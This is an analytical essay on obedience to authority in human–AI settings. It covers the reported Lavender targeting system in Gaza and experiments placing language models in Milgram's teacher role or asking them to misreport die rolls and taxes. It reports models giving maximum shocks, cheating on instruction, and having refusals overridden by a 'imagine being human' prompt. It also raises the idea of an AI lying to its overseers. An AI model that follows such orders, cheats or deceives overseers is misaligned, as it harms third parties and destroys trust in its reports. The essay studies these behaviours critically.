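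Salatino and colleagues' indirect measure of agency, temporal binding, did not match what the cadets said about responsibility. It rose in the morally difficult trials. Because the rise was linked to the difficulty of the trial, it doesn't show that AI made the cadets feel more in control. But it is some evidence against the idea that they had handed their decisions over to a machine, since they would have had most reason to do so in the hard cases. By contrast, Caspar and colleagues usually find that temporal binding weakens when people receive orders from another person.

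Cadets may not be typical. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* found that orders weakened binding in civilians but made no reliable difference to junior cadets, whose binding was already weak when they chose freely. Who gave the orders also made no difference, which suggests the effect on civilians came from having no choice and had little to do with the status of the person in charge.

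Automation can weaken binding even when nobody gives an order. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a simulator experiment in which participants changed an aircraft's course to avoid a conflict with other traffic. The researchers increased automation over four levels, and binding weakened at each step. The participants had less to do, so it is no surprise that they felt less as if they had caused the result. An operator who feels detached from what an AI system does may feel that way for the same reason, and an experiment on obedience to machines would have to rule out this explanation.

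### The Lavender case

The best-known account of people following a machine's output to kill is Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation of the war in Gaza for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. The officers said the army used Lavender only as an aid until about two weeks into the war, when staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved its general use, knowing that about one name in ten would be wrong.

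From then on, the officers said, the army in effect asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order and did not require them to examine the intelligence behind it. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. described himself as "a stamp of approval" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mainly to check that the target was a man.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the supposed system is "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources. Its rules require analysts to examine every target independently and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024) points to a 2023 presentation in which an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". This description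 is hard to reconcile with the denial that any such system exists, but it doesn't show how officers used the tool during the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

Christopher Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless*, thinks the two accounts largely fit together, because he reads the military as describing how its targeting process is supposed to work and the officers as describing what happened under pressure. He calculates that Israel struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours of bombing, too many for its lawyers to review carefully. A former military lawyer replied in the comments that not every target needs a lawyer's review, which weakens the calculation about lawyers. The commenter also said that Elliott trusted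 anonymous sources too much. That objection applies to everything that follows here, since nearly all of what the public knows about the officers' work comes from the officers themselves.

If the officers' account is right, they were obeying their commanders. Lavender existed before the army approved its general use, but its output became something like an order only when the army told officers to treat it as one. People also decided how high a score made someone a target. B. said that on days when they ran short of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold, while their superiors shouted at them to bring more. Two officers said the army allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Lavender supplied the names, much as the learner's wrong answers signaled when Milgram's teachers should give a shock, but commanders had decided what should happen to the people it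 named.

The timing supports this reading. The 100 hours in Elliott's calculation ended well before the army is said to have approved Lavender for general use, so the rush to bomb did not begin with that approval. Other automated tools may have contributed to the early pace, but the officers also attribute the pressure to people. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* repeats what some of them told The Guardian. Before 7 October, several people discussed each individual target and a legal adviser signed it off. Afterwards the pressure to find targets faster grew, and one officer recalled the instruction as "Whatever you can, you bomb."

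Trust in the machine still mattered. B. said the system had proved itself, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This deference to expertise would have made the commanders' order easier to accept. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is close to what Cummings meant by a moral buffer. Another officer defended the policy by saying it wasn't worth an analyst's time to check every junior militant. He seems to have accepted the risk of killing the wrong people because he agreed with the aim, which fits engaged followership at least as well as the agentic state.

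One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision. Like Milgram's interviews, this remark and B.'s description of himself as a stamp cannot establish how responsible the officers felt at the time.

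## Whether obedient AI systems are in an agentic state

Milgram's concept can also apply to the machine that receives the orders. Most of the evidence comes from large language models (LLMs), the systems trained to continue text that run current chatbots and AI agents. Several teams have put LLMs in the teacher's role in Milgram's experiment, and some models continued to the last shock switch. But a model writing a story about the experiment, or repeating its own last answer, can produce the same record as one that gives in to authority.

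### Language models in the teacher's place

The earliest of these experiments was close to fiction writing. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) had a GPT-3 model write the behaviour of 100 imaginary participants, who differed only in title and surname. At each switch, a program described what the learner and experimenter did, and the model wrote what "Mr. Lopez" or "Ms. Wagner" did next. Seventy-five of the 100 went to 450 volts. In one run, the participant stopped by pressing a red stop button that the model had invented.

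The model's training data almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's experiments, so Aher and colleagues also invented a scenario in which participants "submerge" a driver to keep him awake. Again, 75 of 100 continued to the end. The model can't have been reproducing Milgram's results word for word, but the new scenario had the same structure, with a victim who stops responding and an experimenter who insists on continuing.

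How far a model goes also depends on the character it is told to play. In *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024), GPT-4o stopped at level 29.4 on average when given no special personality, and at level 5.5 when its instructions described a very agreeable person. The agreeable characters often worried about the learner and apologised for the shocks.

Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa described a newer study in a 2026 CTech interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. His team ran Google's Gemini, the Chinese model Kimi and two versions of ChatGPT through a digital version of Milgram's experiment 80 times, and 79 per cent of the runs reached 450 volts. When asked afterwards, the models rated the stronger shocks as less moral. Ben-Zion concludes that they understood right and wrong and obeyed anyway.

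However, when a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human. This overrode a refusal and asked the model to play a role, and most accounts of Milgram's experiment say that people in that role usually obey. The moral ratings also don't show whether the model treated the learner as real when it gave the shocks, since it can know that 450 volts is worse than 15 without having done so.

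### Eleven models and 2,640 runs

Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, ran a much larger test on 11 models with downloadable weights. Each model played Alice, an assistant teacher, while a program supplied fixed lines for the experimenter and Bob, the learner. There were 12 shock buttons. Bob called the seventh shock very painful, begged for the shocks to stop after the ninth and fell silent after the eleventh. The model had to begin each reply with PRESSED or REFUSE and could then add a comment. The experimenter had five prods, and a sixth refusal ended the run.

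Pihlakas and Dagohoy varied three things, giving eight conditions, and ran each model 30 times in each condition. In half of the conditions, they deleted the model's comments from the conversation, so that only the words PRESSED and REFUSE remained from its earlier turns. In half, the last prod was a threat to shut the model down instead of Milgram's "You have no other choice". In half, the program inserted every other press into the record as if the model had made it.

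They report that most models "reached or approached the final shock level before refusing". That is true of each model's most obedient runs but describes the typical run poorly. Across all their results, 800 of 2,640 runs, or 30 per cent, ended with the final shock. The table shows how many of the 330 runs in each condition did so.

| What the model saw of its earlier turns | No shutdown threat | Shutdown threat |
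|---|---|---|
| Its own presses and comments | 65 | 61 |
| Its own presses, comments deleted | 105 | 110 |
| Comments kept, every other press inserted | 101 | 103 |
| Comments deleted, every other press inserted | 123 | 132 |

In the condition closest to Milgram's, the models gave the final shock 65 times, a rate of 20 per cent. Three models gave 63 of those shocks: LFM2 (28 of its 30 runs), gpt-oss-20B (20) and Gemma 3n (15). The other eight models gave two in 240 runs. On average, the last button pressed was the seventh, which comes before Bob asks to stop. The three obedient models were fairly small, but the two smallest in the study never gave the final shock in this condition. Kimi K2.5, the largest, never gave it in any condition.

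The published averages for prods show that the three obedient models also reached the end in different ways. Gemma needed no prods in the 15 runs it completed. In its other 15 runs, it refused at some point and no prod changed its answer. LFM2 usually first refused around the ninth button and then gave in, after about two prods per completed run. Of the three, only LFM2 regularly behaved like Milgram's hesitant participants, who objected and then continued when the experimenter insisted.

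The results for gpt-oss-20B are hard to interpret because the program could not read about 40 per cent of the model's replies in this condition. The program deleted them and asked again, up to ten times. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that most were refusals in the wrong format, though they haven't checked. The updated version of their paper, *Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks*, reports that across the conditions this model gave four to eight times as many unreadable replies as valid refusals. If their suspicion is right, gpt-oss-20B often refused, and the program kept asking until it got a press.

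### Obedience or repetition

Deleting the comments raised the number of final shocks from 65 to 105, and inserting presses raised it to 101. The experimenter gave the same orders in all three conditions, and Bob protested in the same words. This suggests that the experimenter's authority isn't the whole explanation, since changing the model's record of its own behaviour also affected how many final shocks it gave.

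Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest that the models were partly continuing a pattern. An LLM produces text by predicting what comes next, and after a long row of PRESSED the most likely next word is PRESSED. Deleting the comments that break up the row strengthens the pattern, and inserting presses lengthens it. Milgram thought people continue a gradual sequence because stopping would mean admitting they had already done wrong, but a model could repeat itself without having that reason.

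There are other explanations for both increases. The comments may have contained reasons to stop, so deleting them may have removed arguments as well as interruptions. Most of the increase after the comments were deleted came from DeepSeek-V3, which went from 0 to 18 final shocks, and Gemma, which went from 15 to 30. Inserting every other press left the model with six decisions instead of 12, so it had fewer chances to refuse. Pihlakas and Dagohoy did no significance tests. They propose hiding the model's past actions altogether, which should make it less obedient if repetition is the cause.

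The shutdown threat made almost no difference, with 406 final shocks in the conditions that included it and 394 in those that didn't. This is weak evidence about whether models respond to threats, because the threat was the fifth prod and many runs ended without it.

### Instructions to cheat

Because Milgram's experiment is so famous, other tasks are a better guide to how models treat harmful instructions. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied both the people who give such instructions and the agents that receive them. In their main task, participants saw a series of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers.

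About 95 per cent of people who reported the rolls themselves were honest. When people delegated the reporting to a machine, honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75 per cent stayed honest if they had to specify which number to report for each roll, about half if they chose example data for training the machine, and about 15 per cent if they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. The dial worked much like Cummings's moral buffer, although these people were giving the orders.

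The vagueness of the dial seems to matter more than whether a machine does the work. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked AI agents to cheat about as often as they asked human agents. In a second task, where participants declared income and the tax on it went to the Red Cross, they intended AI agents to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and human agents 85.0 per cent.

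The agents differed much more. The human agents could earn a bonus for following instructions. Even so, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, only 42 per cent of them obeyed instructions to cheat fully on the die rolls, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4. In the tax task, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also cheated in most cases. These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

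Köbis and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, even when someone else asks them to lie, and that a machine has no such reluctance. If they are right, Milgram's explanation of obedience, that a person's conscience stops governing what they do, does not apply to the machine, which had no conscience to begin with.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the models from cheating. Adding a flat ban on misreporting the die rolls to the end of the user's instructions worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. But a model that stops cheating because of the ban may only be obeying a different instruction.

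Rank makes a smaller difference. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six LLMs play pairs such as a school principal and a teacher. The models complied with unsafe requests, some as mild as asking for a dirty joke, 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points more often when the higher-ranked character made them. GPT-5 complied 7.4 per cent of the time with superiors and 5.2 per cent with subordinates, so most of its compliance did not depend on rank. When it was instructed not to show the effect, both figures fell below half a per cent. In *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini told Science News that the models are copying the dynamics of human conversation.

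### How far the resemblance goes

A person enters the agentic state by leaving an autonomous one. Pihlakas and Dagohoy had no condition like the one in which Milgram's teachers chose the shock level themselves, so their results don't show what the models would have done if left to choose. Köbis and colleagues came closer to that comparison by varying the instruction. GPT-4 reported honestly when asked to be honest and usually cheated when asked to cheat, so the instruction clearly made the difference. But this looks like a system that always follows instructions and has no earlier, self-directed state to leave.

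The models in the shock experiment didn't volunteer either. The program wrote Alice's lines in the opening conversation, so the record showed the model cooperating before it had generated any text. Still, many models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and this training resembles the inhibitor in Milgram's automata. If an authority's order made a model comply with a request it would otherwise have refused, that would be something like an agentic shift. The closest finding is the small effect of rank in Vijjini and colleagues' experiment.

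There is some evidence of strain. LFM2 objected and then gave in, and Pihlakas and Dagohoy say that models expressed distress while continuing to press, though the researchers haven't counted how often. But accounts of Milgram's experiment are full of distressed teachers, so a model playing the teacher would write distressed lines whether or not anything in it corresponded to distress. Milgram's participants also sweated and trembled, which is harder to explain as acting. In Milgram's theory, protest helps people to continue, but the models gave fewer final shocks when they could see their earlier comments.

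The evidence on responsibility is weaker still. Ben-Zion's models condemned the shocks, but a person can think the shocks are wrong and still hold the experimenter responsible. Researchers could ask a model who was to blame, but it might repeat the usual answer from accounts of Milgram's experiment. Psychologists can compare what people say about responsibility with temporal binding, but none of these experiments had a similar second measure for a model.

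Following a known script could explain much of the models' behaviour in the shock experiments, including their hesitation, but not why models also cheated on die rolls and taxes, where they had no famous story of obedience to follow. Training to follow instructions is enough to explain the cheating. Calling it an agentic state would add a claim about lost responsibility that none of these experiments supports.

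### Obedience as a design aim

An AI system that follows harmful orders is dangerous whatever its state of mind. Developers of AI systems therefore have to decide how obedient to make them, even if Milgram's theory doesn't apply to AI systems.

Robbins uses the Milgram tapes to distinguish obedience from alignment, which in AI means getting a system to act on the right goals or values. The teachers who gave every shock obeyed the experimenter's demands to continue but did not serve the study's stated purpose. A developer who wants an aligned system therefore has to say what it should be aligned to. The user's latest demand, the purpose behind it and the interests of other people can all conflict.

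An essay from the Brookings Institution also argues against making obedience the aim. One reason comes from Köbis and colleagues, who found that more than half of their human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they could have earned money by doing so. An employer who replaces such people with obedient machines no longer has to persuade anyone to take part in a fraud.

*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code places human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and to leave a task unfinished if it could finish only by circumventing the rules. The argument for this is that a model may be wrong about what is right, and people need to be able to stop it when it is. But human control protects the learner only if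 the person in control wants to protect him, and in Milgram's laboratory that person was the experimenter, who told participants to continue the shocks.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is meant to let Claude refuse instructions while people keep control of it. Claude may decline to take part in something it judges wrong, as a conscientious objector would, even when the instruction comes from Anthropic. It may not use deception or sabotage to stop people from correcting it or shutting it down. Jan Rensaleer, the engineer who told Milgram's experimenter that he did have a choice, refused openly, as the constitution allows. In the telephone condition, some teachers instead lied about the shock level to spare the learner pain. An AI system that did the same would leave its overseers unable to trust its reports.

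Both companies let a model stop work, but neither lets it resist being stopped. They differ mainly in how far a model may refuse on its own moral judgement. That judgement can be mistaken, and a widely used model could make the same mistake in thousands of places at once. After a mistaken refusal, people can usually do the task another way, although in an emergency the delay could do harm. But if a model carries out a harmful order, the harm may be impossible to undo.

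Refusal also depends on the software around the model. Pihlakas and Dagohoy recommend training models to refuse in the format the software requires and keeping the models' past hesitations in the record. Developers could also make the software stop and alert a person when it can't read a reply. In the shock experiment, the software prompted the model again instead, so a model that had meant to refuse could end up pressing the button.
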